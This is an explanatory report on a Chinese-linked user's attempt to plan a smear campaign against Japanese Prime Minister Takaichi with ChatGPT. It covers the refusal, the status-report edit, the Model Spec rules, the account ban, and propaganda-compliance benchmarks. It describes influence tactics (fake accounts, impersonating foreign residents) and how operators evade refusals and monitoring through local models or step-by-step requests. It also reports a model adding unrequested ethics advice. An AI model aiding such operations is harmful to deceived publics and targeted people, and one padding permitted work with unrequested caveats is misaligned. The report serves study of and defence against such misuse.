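# The Chinese-linked attempt to plan a smear campaign against Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi with ChatGPT

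## Background: Takaichi, Beijing and China's covert online campaigns

In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the conservative politician who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which suggests that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) made the episode public on 25 February 2026. It described the account, the company's decision to ban it, and scattered matching posts on X, YouTube and other sites, almost none of which had attracted an audience.

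Researchers call this kind of campaign a covert influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, usually through fake accounts. This secrecy distinguishes it from ordinary propaganda. People can discount a Chinese government spokesman's denunciation of Takaichi at a press briefing because they know who is speaking, but they cannot do the same with a post by a police employee posing as an irritated Japanese voter.

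The order of events matters in this case, and it is easy to get wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Takaichi sends a message condemning Chinese Communist Party oppression in Inner Mongolia to a conference in Tokyo |
| 4 October | The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main governing party, elects her leader |
| 9 October | Activists present the same message at a second event |
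| Mid-October | The user asks ChatGPT to help plan the campaign |
| 21 October | Parliament elects Takaichi prime minister |
| End of October | The user asks ChatGPT to edit the status report |
| 7 November | Takaichi tells parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival |
| 8 February 2026 | The LDP wins a landslide in a snap election |
| 25 February | OpenAI publishes the case |

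### Takaichi's path to office

Takaichi represents a district in Nara, in western Japan. She served twice as minister for internal affairs and communications and was minister for economic security from 2022 to 2024. In foreign policy she follows her mentor, former prime minister Shinzo Abe. An expert in ISPI's *Japan and China a rough start under Takaichi* called her policy a "souped up version" of Abe's doctrine, with more defence spending and faster purchases of cruise missiles.

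Takaichi won the LDP leadership in a run-off against Shinjiro Koizumi, by 185 votes to 156. The LDP leader usually becomes prime minister, but the party had lost its majority, and on 10 October Komeito, its partner of 26 years, left the coalition. Takaichi had no replacement until 20 October, when the Japan Innovation Party agreed to support her. The user made the request to ChatGPT at about the time when she led the largest party in parliament but did not yet have the votes to govern.

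In public, Beijing was polite but reserved. After the LDP vote, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the result Japan's internal affair but added that Tokyo must honour its commitments on history and Taiwan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Urges Japan to Honor Commitments on History, Taiwan After Takaichi's Election*. When parliament elected her prime minister, the ministry said it had "noted" the result and hoped for a relationship of mutual benefit, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China's fundamental position on relations with Japan consistent, clear* (2025).

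### The message on Inner Mongolia

Inner Mongolia is an autonomous region in northern China, bordering the independent state of Mongolia. Activists who want it to break away call it Southern Mongolia. In 2021 Japanese legislators formed a parliamentary group to support them, and Takaichi was its president in October 2025.

On 1 October, China's national day, the pro-independence Inner Mongolian People's Party marked its centenary with a conference in a parliamentary building in Tokyo. Takaichi sent a message, which the Southern Mongolian Human Rights Information Center, an advocacy group in New York, reproduced in full (SMHRIC, 2025). She expressed "deep indignation" at the Chinese Communist Party's continuing oppression in the region. She conceded that there were limits to what people in Japan could do, but promised that her group would keep working with the activists to make the issue better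 known.

Takaichi was a candidate for the party leadership when she sent that message, and she won three days later. When activists presented it again on 9 October, at a forum in another parliamentary building, she was likely to become Japan's next prime minister. The forum's opening address, *開会挨拶* (2025), congratulated her on her victory, and a report on the two events by the Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan exile government, described her as poised to take office. Her new position probably did more to draw Beijing's attention than the wording of the message.

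The setting would have annoyed Chinese officials in any case, because they see the question as one of territory as much as human rights. According to the Central Tibetan Administration, the events were meant to protest against Chinese "occupation" and assert a right to independence. Tibetan, Uyghur, Hong Kong and Taiwanese representatives spoke alongside the Mongols. Tsakhiagiin Elbegdorj, a former president of Mongolia, told the first conference that Mongols on both sides of the border are one people. *The International Conference Commemorating the 100th Anniversary* (hidetoshi.website, 2025), written by one of the conference's Japanese supporters, traces the movement back to a party founded on 13 October 1925. Takaichi's own text was a little more careful than the other statements. She greeted the centenary of a movement for "freedom and independence", but wished the region a future of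 freedom and happiness.

In the opening address on 9 October, the speaker said that hundreds of thousands of Mongols fell victim to the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent political campaign of 1966 to 1976, and accused the authorities of banning teaching in Mongolian and ruining the region's grasslands. These are the activists' own charges. The speaker also spoke with pride of earlier Mongol nationalists who had worked closely with Japan in the first half of the twentieth century. Given that history, Chinese officials are unlikely to see Japanese encouragement of Mongol separatism as a new idea.

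According to SMHRIC, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that using human rights issues to vilify China and hold back its development was "doomed to fail". SMHRIC is the only source for the quotation and gives no date for it. The ministry's English transcripts of Guo's briefings, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2025* and the one for 10 October, contain no question about Takaichi's message. But the phrasing sounds like Guo, who used the words "vilify China" about a British spying case on 9 October.

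OpenAI says the user made the request after Takaichi "publicly criticized" human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, but it does not quote the criticism. Her message fits that description in subject and date. The plan's favourable posts about life in Inner Mongolia also suggest a connection, since they would be odd in a smear campaign against a Japanese politician unless her comments on the region had provoked it.

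Takaichi said less about Inner Mongolia once she was in office. On 31 October she met China's leader, Xi Jinping, for the first time. She told reporters afterwards that she had expressed serious concern about Hong Kong and Xinjiang, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae regarding the Japan-China Summit Meeting* (2025). When a reporter asked whether Inner Mongolia had come up, she referred again to Xinjiang, Hong Kong and "other such cases", and did not say that she had mentioned it.

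### The Taiwan remarks came later

Takaichi's suggestion on 7 November that Japan might defend Taiwan cannot have prompted the plan for a smear campaign, because the user had approached ChatGPT about three weeks earlier, in mid-October. People who read about the campaign in the news could still easily take it for revenge over Taiwan. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), for instance, correctly names the Inner Mongolia criticism as the occasion, then adds that Takaichi also infuriated Beijing with her Taiwan remarks, without mentioning there that she made them after the user had approached ChatGPT.

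Takaichi's well-known sympathy for Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, is harder to rule out as a motive. On 10 October a delegation of Japanese lawmakers in Taipei gave Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, a handwritten letter from her, Taiwan News reported. At the end of the month she met a Taiwanese representative on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Pacific economies and posted photographs of the meeting. Beijing accused her of violating the principle that there is only one China in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on Japanese Leader’s Wrongful Comments and Actions* (2025). However, the posts about Taiwan that OpenAI connects with the operation began only in November.

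On 7 November, an opposition member asked Takaichi in parliament about a hypothetical crisis. She answered that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, in the translation by TVB News' *China hits back at Japan over Takaichi's Taiwan comments* (2025). Japanese security law uses this term for a situation in which the country's armed forces may fight alongside an ally even if nobody has attacked Japan itself. Earlier prime ministers had generally avoided explicitly applying it to Taiwan.

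The quarrel escalated within days. China's consul general in Osaka, Xue Jian, posted what looked like a threat against her, and the Foreign Ministry in Beijing defended him. The ministry announced in *Vice Foreign Minister Sun Weidong Makes Serious Démarches* (2025) that a vice foreign minister had summoned Japan's ambassador on 13 November. It also demanded a retraction and warned that Japan must otherwise "bear all consequences", according to Daily Maverick's *China urges Japan PM to retract 'egregious' remarks on Taiwan* (2025). The next day, Tokyo summoned China's ambassador over Xue's post, according to the Japanese account, *Exchange between Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs FUNAKOSHI Takehiro to Chinese Ambassador* (2025).

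Japan then sent a senior envoy to Beijing to say that its policy had not changed, according to Michigan Public's *Tensions flare between Japan and China over PM Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2025), but the visit did little to ease the dispute. On 21 November China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, sent a letter of complaint to the UN Secretary-General. Beijing also curtailed trade with Japan and Chinese tourism there, and Takaichi did not withdraw her remarks, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Japan’s Takaichi Stands Firm on Taiwan*. In December Chinese forces held drills around Taiwan.

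This gave anyone campaigning against Takaichi a much better subject than Inner Mongolia, which few Japanese voters think about. From November, accounts that OpenAI links to the operation posted English-language attacks on her over Taiwan.

Beijing's open pressure did Takaichi no visible harm at the polls. On 8 February 2026 the LDP won 315 of the 465 seats in the lower house. In *The party needs an enemy*, a commentary for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, Bogusz (2026) argues that the pressure was meant at least to split her coalition and bring about an LDP defeat, and that it may have strengthened the party instead. Bogusz infers these aims from Beijing's conduct. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China vows ‘resolute response’ to any reckless acts after Japan’s election* (2026), China repeated its demand for a retraction a day after the vote and promised a "resolute response"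 to reckless acts.

The dispute has since eased a little but has not ended. The Korea Times' *Japan PM calls China 'important neighbor', pledges stable relationship* (2026) reported that Takaichi called China an "important neighbor" in a policy speech on 5 October 2026. On 19 November, after an APEC meeting in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, she said that Japan's position on Taiwan was unchanged. In the rest of the headline to *Takaichi claims to stick to bilateral diplomatic document with China* (2026), the state-run Global Times complained that this was not a retraction.

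### Spamouflage and the Chinese police

Besides open pressure such as summonses, letters and trade restrictions, China uses covert online campaigns that predate Takaichi's premiership. The best known is Spamouflage (from "spam" and "camouflage"), also called Dragonbridge, a network of fake accounts active since 2017. Its accounts praise the Chinese Communist Party and harass dissidents and journalists abroad, and in the early 2020s they also began posting about American and Taiwanese politics. The network posts in bulk but has mostly failed to attract an audience.

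Attribution, or establishing who ran an operation, is much harder than seeing that its accounts favour Beijing, and careful investigators state how confident they are. In August 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement and announced that it had taken down thousands of the network's accounts. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Japan’s technology paradox* puts the network's reach at more than 50 platforms and 40 languages, and notes that Meta called it the largest such operation in history. The phrase "individuals associated with" links the operation to the police without naming a unit or claiming to know who gave the orders. OpenAI uses almost the same words for the ChatGPT user.

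A few months earlier, in April 2023, the US Department of Justice had charged 34 officers of China's national police over a campaign to silence and threaten dissidents in the United States and elsewhere. According to OpenAI's summary, the officers allegedly used fake social media accounts to harass critics of the party, broke into their livestreams, tried to recruit sympathetic influencers, and published one dissident's private details. They also allegedly recruited a security engineer at a Western communications company. These are allegations in a criminal complaint, and OpenAI does not equate the officers' campaign with Spamouflage. But they describe police officers doing this as a job, which matters for judging the ChatGPT user's claims. The user described many of the same tactics under the name "cyber special operations", meaning police campaigns, online and offline, against critics at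 home and abroad.

Japan had been a target before. DFRLab's researchers list a coordinated Chinese campaign in 2023 against the release of treated wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant, which Microsoft documented, and a Chinese network posting in Japanese that Meta found in August of that year. In October 2024 the newspaper Nikkei identified nearly 200 fake pro-China accounts on X that were spreading videos in favour of independence for Okinawa, the southern prefecture that hosts most of the American troops in Japan. The videos drew a notable number of likes, shares and replies, but their text and subtitles were mainly in Chinese, so it is doubtful that they reached many Japanese people. The wastewater and Okinawa campaigns concerned a policy and a territorial question, whereas the user who approached ChatGPT in October 2025 wanted to target an individual politician.

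OpenAI has published periodic reports on the misuse of its models since early 2024. The February 2026 report remains the main source for the Takaichi case, because the evidence begins with the user's ChatGPT prompts, and OpenAI has released only a summary of them. The *June 2026 Threat Report* briefly discusses the same user.

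## The plan ChatGPT refused and the report it edited

According to OpenAI, the user asked ChatGPT in mid-October for help planning the campaign. The user had already listed six main elements and suggested methods for some of them. Only one element, praise of conditions in Inner Mongolia, was obviously connected with China. Most of the others concerned subjects that Japanese people were already arguing about, so another angry post would not look foreign.

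### The six elements

The most basic part of the plan was to post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them, which usually means having other accounts like, repost and answer a comment so that it looks popular. This would make hostility to her seem more common than it was. Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* says the user asked ChatGPT itself to post and spread the comments, but according to OpenAI, posting was only part of the plan that the user wanted help with.

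The user also wanted to attack Takaichi's stance on immigrants, and suggested sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. Immigration was already a contested issue in Japan. The nationalist party Sanseito had made large gains in the July 2025 upper house election with the slogan "Japanese First", and Takaichi had promised a stricter policy on foreigners when she ran for the LDP leadership. The method is odd because foreign residents cannot vote in Japan's national elections, and their complaints might well have pleased people who liked Takaichi's position. The emails make more sense as an attempt to worry other politicians while she still needed votes from outside her party. OpenAI does not say which politicians the user had in mind. Because emails leave no public trace, outside researchers cannot tell whether anyone sent them.

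The user proposed using fake social media accounts and co-opting local internet users to create online pressure over the cost of living. Prices were a real grievance, with inflation at about 3% a year and the price of rice having roughly doubled in the year to spring 2025. Takaichi could hardly have caused this, since she had not yet governed, but she now led the party that had been in power. Real users are valuable to a covert operation because their followers know them and platforms have little reason to remove them. It is unclear whether the user meant to pay, persuade or deceive the local users.

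The accusation of far-right leanings also drew on long-standing criticism in Japan of Takaichi's nationalism, particularly her visits to Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine that honours the country's war dead, including convicted war criminals. The accusation could have put off moderate voters, and perhaps also the smaller parties whose support she was seeking.

Anger at US tariffs was the part of the plan least directed at Takaichi personally. In July 2025 Japan had accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports, in a deal she did not negotiate. According to OpenAI, the user wanted to use Japan's relations with America to draw attention away from its relations with China.

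The positive comments about "actual conditions" in Inner Mongolia were the only direct response to what Takaichi had said. On this subject, the user had no existing quarrel in Japan to exploit and would first have had to get people interested in Inner Mongolia.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter that accompanied the February publication, that the posts that followed were meant to inflame domestic debates about immigration and economic strain. A real Japanese voter could have made many of the same complaints in good faith. The plan's deception lay mostly in the fake accounts and false identities, at least some of which the user described openly in the request.

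### The refusal and the status report

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and OpenAI says the user "paused their inputs". OpenAI does not mention the user trying to reword the request or hide its purpose, as people often do to get around a refusal.

The user returned about two weeks later, at the end of October, when Takaichi was already prime minister. They pasted in a status report on the campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report's main topics were negative comments, immigration, living conditions, far-right links and tariffs, which are the first five elements of the plan as OpenAI lists them. Since the same account supplied both texts, OpenAI's judgement that they concern the same campaign seems right. But the campaign may not have gone as the user described, because officials who report on their own work have reason to make it sound impressive.

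The user claimed to have launched a set of hashtags, including 右翼共生者, which OpenAI translates as "right-wing symbiont". Few people would use such an odd phrase by chance, so OpenAI's investigators could search for it. The user also claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support, but did not name them. OpenAI does not report that any of them agreed.

According to the user's assessment, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. This makes the user's description of the campaign a little more believable, since someone inventing a success would not have needed to mention such losses. The user could also have mentioned them to excuse poor results.

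The status report did not mention Inner Mongolia, and OpenAI does not explain why. The operators may have dropped that part of the plan because posts praising life in a Chinese region would have suggested that China was behind the campaign, or because the posts would have publicised the criticism that Beijing disliked. Another team may have handled it, or nobody may have started on it yet.

OpenAI writes that the user "used ChatGPT to edit" such status reports, and the only refusal it mentions concerns the plan, but it does not explicitly say that ChatGPT edited this report. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* also describes an account that regularly had its reports reviewed and edited.

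Most of those other reports concerned not Takaichi but what the user called 网络特战 (*wangluo tezhan*), or "cyber special operations"; *tezhan* is a common Chinese abbreviation for military special operations. In one report the user claimed that 300 operators in their province were working on influence operations, and other updates referred to equivalent teams elsewhere in China. The user described thousands of accounts, many of them fake, which had made millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on more than 300 foreign platforms. They also referred to over 100 tactics, from drowning out critical conversations to filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts. In some more extreme cases, operators allegedly spread a fake obituary of a living dissident, posed as US immigration officials to warn another, and forged documents from an American county court. One update suggests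 that the posts had little effect, since fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 on Western platforms had drawn over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI matched some of the user's claims to activity online but could not confirm the staff numbers, and CyberScoop notes that there is evidence of only one ChatGPT account. Baker still concludes that the reports describe a standing function of the security services, which she considers more important than how many people saw the posts.

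### Why a model may refuse a plan but edit a report

The plan ChatGPT refused to write could have given the user new ideas to act on. When ChatGPT edited a status report on the same campaign, it only improved the wording of what the user claimed to have done already.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave. This version dates from 27 October 2025, after the request for a plan and probably just before the request for an edit. But OpenAI had adopted the relevant rules by February 2025. The blogger thezvi summarized that month's version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listing both the ban on targeted political manipulation and the permission to transform certain restricted content.

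Two rules in the October version fit the request for a plan. The first bars models from giving advice, instructions or content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for ways to turn Indian voters against their government, which is very close to what the user wanted to do in Japan. The second bars models from facilitating illicit behaviour, and OpenAI expressly includes improving a plan the user has supplied.

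The political rule allows ChatGPT to write a persuasive speech for or against a named politician if the speech is for a broad audience and does not exploit the characteristics of a particular group. If the user had asked only for a post criticizing the LDP's record on prices, ChatGPT could have written it without breaking the rule. But the user proposed to impersonate foreign residents, and it is hard to see an innocent reason for that.

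Other users have got further by making smaller requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a small China-origin network that it calls "Nine—emdash Line". ChatGPT wrote social media posts for the network, including attacks on the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, and advised it on how to attract attention on TikTok. OpenAI does not explain why the model complied, but a likely reason is that a single post reveals much less about its purpose than a plan for a whole campaign does.

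The Model Spec offers some support for the edit. OpenAI tells its models to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or correct text the user has supplied, even if they should not write the same text from scratch, because the user already has the content and many simpler tools can do the same work. This exception covers "restricted content", which includes targeted political manipulation. But it does not override the separate rule against facilitating illicit behaviour, so it would permit the edit only if polishing the status report did not help the campaign.

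ChatGPT arguably should have refused the edit as well. OpenAI wants its models to decline once a user reveals illicit intent, even if they would give the same help to somebody else, and a progress report on a covert smear campaign strongly suggests such intent. Better prose could also have helped the unit impress its superiors and win more staff or money. However, journalists, researchers and content moderators have good reasons to edit texts about influence operations, and a model may not be able to distinguish them from an operator. If the user had opened a new conversation, ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier request. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse, and it leaves much of the detection to monitoring outside the conversation.

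The edit probably did little harm. Any competent colleague could have done it for the operators, and the text they pasted in gave OpenAI its best evidence that the campaign existed. But OpenAI has not said which rule ChatGPT applied to either request, and it admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so ChatGPT may simply have been inconsistent.

### OpenAI's rules for users and the account ban

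The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI has separate rules for its customers, which the user could break even when ChatGPT complied with a request. The version of 29 January 2025 was in force in mid-October. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) replaced it on 29 October, around the time of the user's second request, although OpenAI had posted the new text by 3 October. OpenAI described the revision in its changelog as a single set of policies for all its products.

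The new text does not mention covert influence operations by name. It does contain a general ban on using OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people, and several more specific prohibitions that cover most of the plan:

- Deceit, spam and impersonation, which fit the fake accounts and the emails from supposed foreign residents.
- Harassment and defamation, which would fit false accusations against Takaichi.
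- Political campaigning and foreign election interference. Campaigning is the better fit, since in mid-October Japan had not yet called the general election that it held in February.
- National security or intelligence work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved.

OpenAI was enforcing similar rules before the new text took effect. In its October 2025 threat report, it reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024 for violating its usage policies, including covert influence operations. It also wrote that accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities had violated its policies on national security uses. It did not list police work separately until *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, added law enforcement to the purposes that need OpenAI's approval.

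When ChatGPT refuses a request, the account stays open and the user can ask for something else, whereas a ban is OpenAI's decision to end the user's access. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company looks for violations with automated tools and human review, and also responds to user reports. OpenAI may then issue a warning, limit the account or terminate it, depending on factors such as how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before.

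OpenAI can ban people for requests that look harmless individually. In its October threat report, it described a "gray zone" of tasks such as translation and website design, and said it therefore looks at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. One person it banned had asked for help with promotional materials and project plans for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a Chinese government client. Another, probably connected to a government entity, wanted a proposal for a system to warn police about the movements of Uyghurs whom they considered high-risk. Neither used ChatGPT to do the monitoring. Most requests from the person behind the Takaichi campaign were also for help with official paperwork.

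If OpenAI had banned the account as soon as ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, it would not have received the status report or the hashtag that led it to the posts. It is not known whether OpenAI left the account open on purpose.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not released the prompts or the status report in full, so readers cannot tell how detailed the plan was or how much of the description is in the user's own words. The user was editing periodic status reports, which people normally write for colleagues or superiors, so Lyngaas's comparison of the habit to keeping a diary, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, may be misleading.

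OpenAI has not named the model version either, so nobody outside the company can test how reliably the same model refuses similar requests. It also has not published the wording of the refusal, which matters because OpenAI encourages its models to offer an acceptable alternative when they decline. In one example in the Model Spec, a user asks for posts to stir up anti-government feeling among young people in Britain by playing on their economic anxieties. The recommended answer declines but offers posts about personal finance and the British economy for a broad audience. If ChatGPT offered the user something similar about the cost of living in Japan, the refusal was less complete than it sounds.

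The date of the ban is also missing, but it must fall between the end of October 2025 and 25 February 2026, when OpenAI announced the ban. Its investigators recorded view counts on the operation's videos on 28 November, so they had found the account by then.

OpenAI has not said whether the refusal triggered a review. Lyngaas reports that OpenAI banned the user after discovering the activity, but not how the company discovered it. The refused request may have alerted OpenAI, in which case its staff could have been watching when the user returned with the status report. But they may just as well have found the account later through something else, such as the many reports on dissidents, and only then gone back through its history and found the plan against Takaichi.

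## What the refusal changed when other AI models were available

When ChatGPT refused to help in mid-October, the user already had six lines of attack and some ideas for carrying them out. Two weeks later, the user reported progress on five of them. The refusal did not stop the campaign, but it may have made the campaign less effective or easier to discover.

### Which models the operators used

OpenAI writes that the operation "appears to have gone ahead without using our model", and that the posts it found did not appear to come from its models. OpenAI is in a good position to judge, since its investigators matched ChatGPT's output exactly with posts on X and Telegram in a Russian case in the same publication. But they could only check the posts they found, and many others had probably disappeared when platforms removed the operation's accounts.

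The evidence for locally run models comes from the user, whose status reports describe using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, mostly with open-weight models on the operators' own machines. One monthly report says the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are Chinese language models, while YOLOv8 recognises objects in pictures, which makes it more useful for surveillance than for propaganda. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, and the word "experimented" leaves the extent of use unclear. OpenAI also does not report the user saying that anyone used these models against Takaichi. None of the three generates pictures, so if the cartoons labelled as AI-generated on Pixiv really were, whoever made them used another tool.

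Some journalists have connected these claims. Axios reported that the campaign went ahead "likely using locally hosted Chinese AI models, according to OpenAI". Axios may have heard this from Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, who briefed reporters, but OpenAI's published account does not make the connection. SC Media's *OpenAI*, a short summary of a story in The Register, goes further and describes the refusal as "prompting" the user to turn to other language models. Nothing OpenAI has published establishes that. The teams may have been using local models long before October, in which case the user did not switch. Lyngaas is more careful, writing that "other tools" generated much of the wider network's content.

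It is also possible that people wrote most of the posts against Takaichi themselves. The 300 operators that the user claimed could have written insults and added a hashtag quickly.

### Why a developer cannot monitor a local model

ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can store every request, scan it for signs of abuse and close the user's account. An open-weight model is a file of numbers that anyone can download. When operators run it on their own machine, their requests and the model's answers stay there. The developer has no account to close and cannot recall the copy or make anyone install a safer version.

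*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small open-weight models suit covert work by people who care more about deniability than about having the best model. The researchers ran political personas on ordinary hardware to show that small groups could do such work too.

A local model may still refuse a request, because developers train refusals into the model itself. But nobody outside the office will hear about the request. People have also published altered versions of some models that refuse less often. Chinese police could also use a Chinese company's online service. The company could see their requests, but it is very unlikely to publish a report about them.

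### How often models comply

The refusal hindered the user less if other models would readily have helped. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested how readily 17 models from eight companies help with state propaganda in *InfoOps Bench*. They monitor outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extract claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them, leaving out any that a fact check finds to be true. Each week they sample 50 claims and ask every model, in four different wordings, for social media content promoting each one. None of the wordings mentions propaganda or the claim's source.

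Another AI model judges the answers, and its verdicts on compliance matched those of human judges about 92% of the time. A model complies if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it more harmful. The researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and about 50 well-documented facts that are critical of China. These are some of the results from July 2026:

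| Model | Developer | State claims (% compliance) | Harmless facts (%) | China-critical facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 9.0 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 13.2 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 25.3 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 44.5 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 61.7 | 96 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 63.8 | 98 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66.5 | 91 | 86 |
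| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 66.6 | 96 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 78.3 | 97 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral | 90.7 | 96 | 98 |

The open-weight models from DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Mistral all complied more than 60% of the time. Google's Gemini models, which are only available as a service, complied about as often as DeepSeek's, so closed models are not reliably stricter. The Ministral models were the most helpful to a propagandist, because they made the claim worse in more than 60% of their answers, for instance by inventing details.

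Some of the low scores reflect general caution about politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with only 70% of the requests about harmless facts because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as watering the post down.

The Chinese models' caution would have done little to stop someone attacking Takaichi for Beijing. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts about 96% of the harmless facts but only 18% of the facts critical of China, and it promoted two thirds of the state claims. A filter on Moonshot's online service blocked 55 of 200 requests critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. A downloaded model does not include such a filter. Quelle and colleagues tested all 17 models through online services, so their results may make some open-weight models look more cautious than local copies would be.

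These results suggest that the user could easily have found a model to write posts. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 models produced a post almost every time, though they often toned the claim down. Quelle and colleagues also cite DisElect, an earlier benchmark that Williams and colleagues described in a 2025 paper on election disinformation. According to that paper's title, language models can "consistently generate high-quality content" for such operations. But Quelle and colleagues' results do not show how other models would have answered the user's actual request, because they asked for posts, while the user wanted help with a plan that openly involved fake identities. They also did not test DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5, and they worked only in English, which they think probably understates compliance in other languages.

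Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests that are closer to what the user asked for. The company gave two of its Claude models 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the figures fell to 94% and 90%, so a patient operator might get some help even from a strict model.

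Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction. Anyone who could download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards would get similar help, so refusals by closed models will probably matter less as open-weight models improve.

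### Whether the work simply moves elsewhere

A Russian network called CopyCop is the best example of an operation that AI companies can no longer hinder by refusing requests. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes more than 300 websites that the network set up in 2025, most of them posing as news outlets. Recorded Future concludes that CopyCop very likely generates their content with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to fund.

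But the network has had problems running its own models. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, complained in January 2025 that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. The network has also published articles with the model's notes to its operator left in, including a supposed exclusive about Russian plans to attack Ukraine that ended by saying "the tone is objective and factual". Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's restrictions can make it worse at following instructions, which makes such slips more likely. The slips also helped the researchers work out which models the network was probably using.

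These problems may not have affected the Chinese operators much. CopyCop probably used small models, and the full version of DeepSeek-R1 is far more capable. CopyCop also regularly attracts real readers despite its mistakes.

Operators keep returning to services that can monitor them, which suggests that local models do not meet all their needs. The Takaichi user brought status reports to ChatGPT even though local models were supposedly already handling internal paperwork. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) did the same, and OpenAI could not determine why. In August 2025, *AI Propaganda factories* noted that nobody had observed a confirmed state actor running a significant operation on models hosted by a provider. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described Russian state media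 staff and Iranian propaganda institutions doing much of their work on Claude.

A company that monitors its AI service can sometimes see an operation before the public does. Social media platforms usually notice one only once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic says it may see the planning and writing. AI companies can also share what they learn. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to someone in Kenya who was using Claude to write batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous. A ban at one company evidently does not always end an operation, but OpenAI's tip would have helped little if the operator had been running a local model.

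Refusals can also limit the harm an operation does without ending it. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for a version based on anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected the people who would have been named. In Malaysia, a company selling election manipulation responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building its system.

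The useful evidence came from the user's requests, which OpenAI could read, and the refusal added little to it. If ChatGPT had drafted the plan and the posts, OpenAI would have had more to search for, including their exact wording. Other operators may be more careful now that OpenAI has published the case, and Axios suggests watching whether they change their tactics. An operator who has read about it would have good reason to write the next status report on a local model, where OpenAI could not see it.

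### Whether the campaign needed AI to write its posts

If the campaign already had plenty of text, losing access to ChatGPT would not have mattered much. OpenAI's case on Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, offers a comparison. Someone linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets in response to a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The least-viewed tweet came from an account with 827 followers and received 57 views. The most-viewed came from an account with over 600,000 followers and received more than 150,000 views. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the tweets.

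Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, so some may have been better than others. But the most-viewed tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed one, and better wording is unlikely to explain much of that difference. Since ChatGPT wrote all six, we also can't tell from this comparison whether tweets written by people would have done better.

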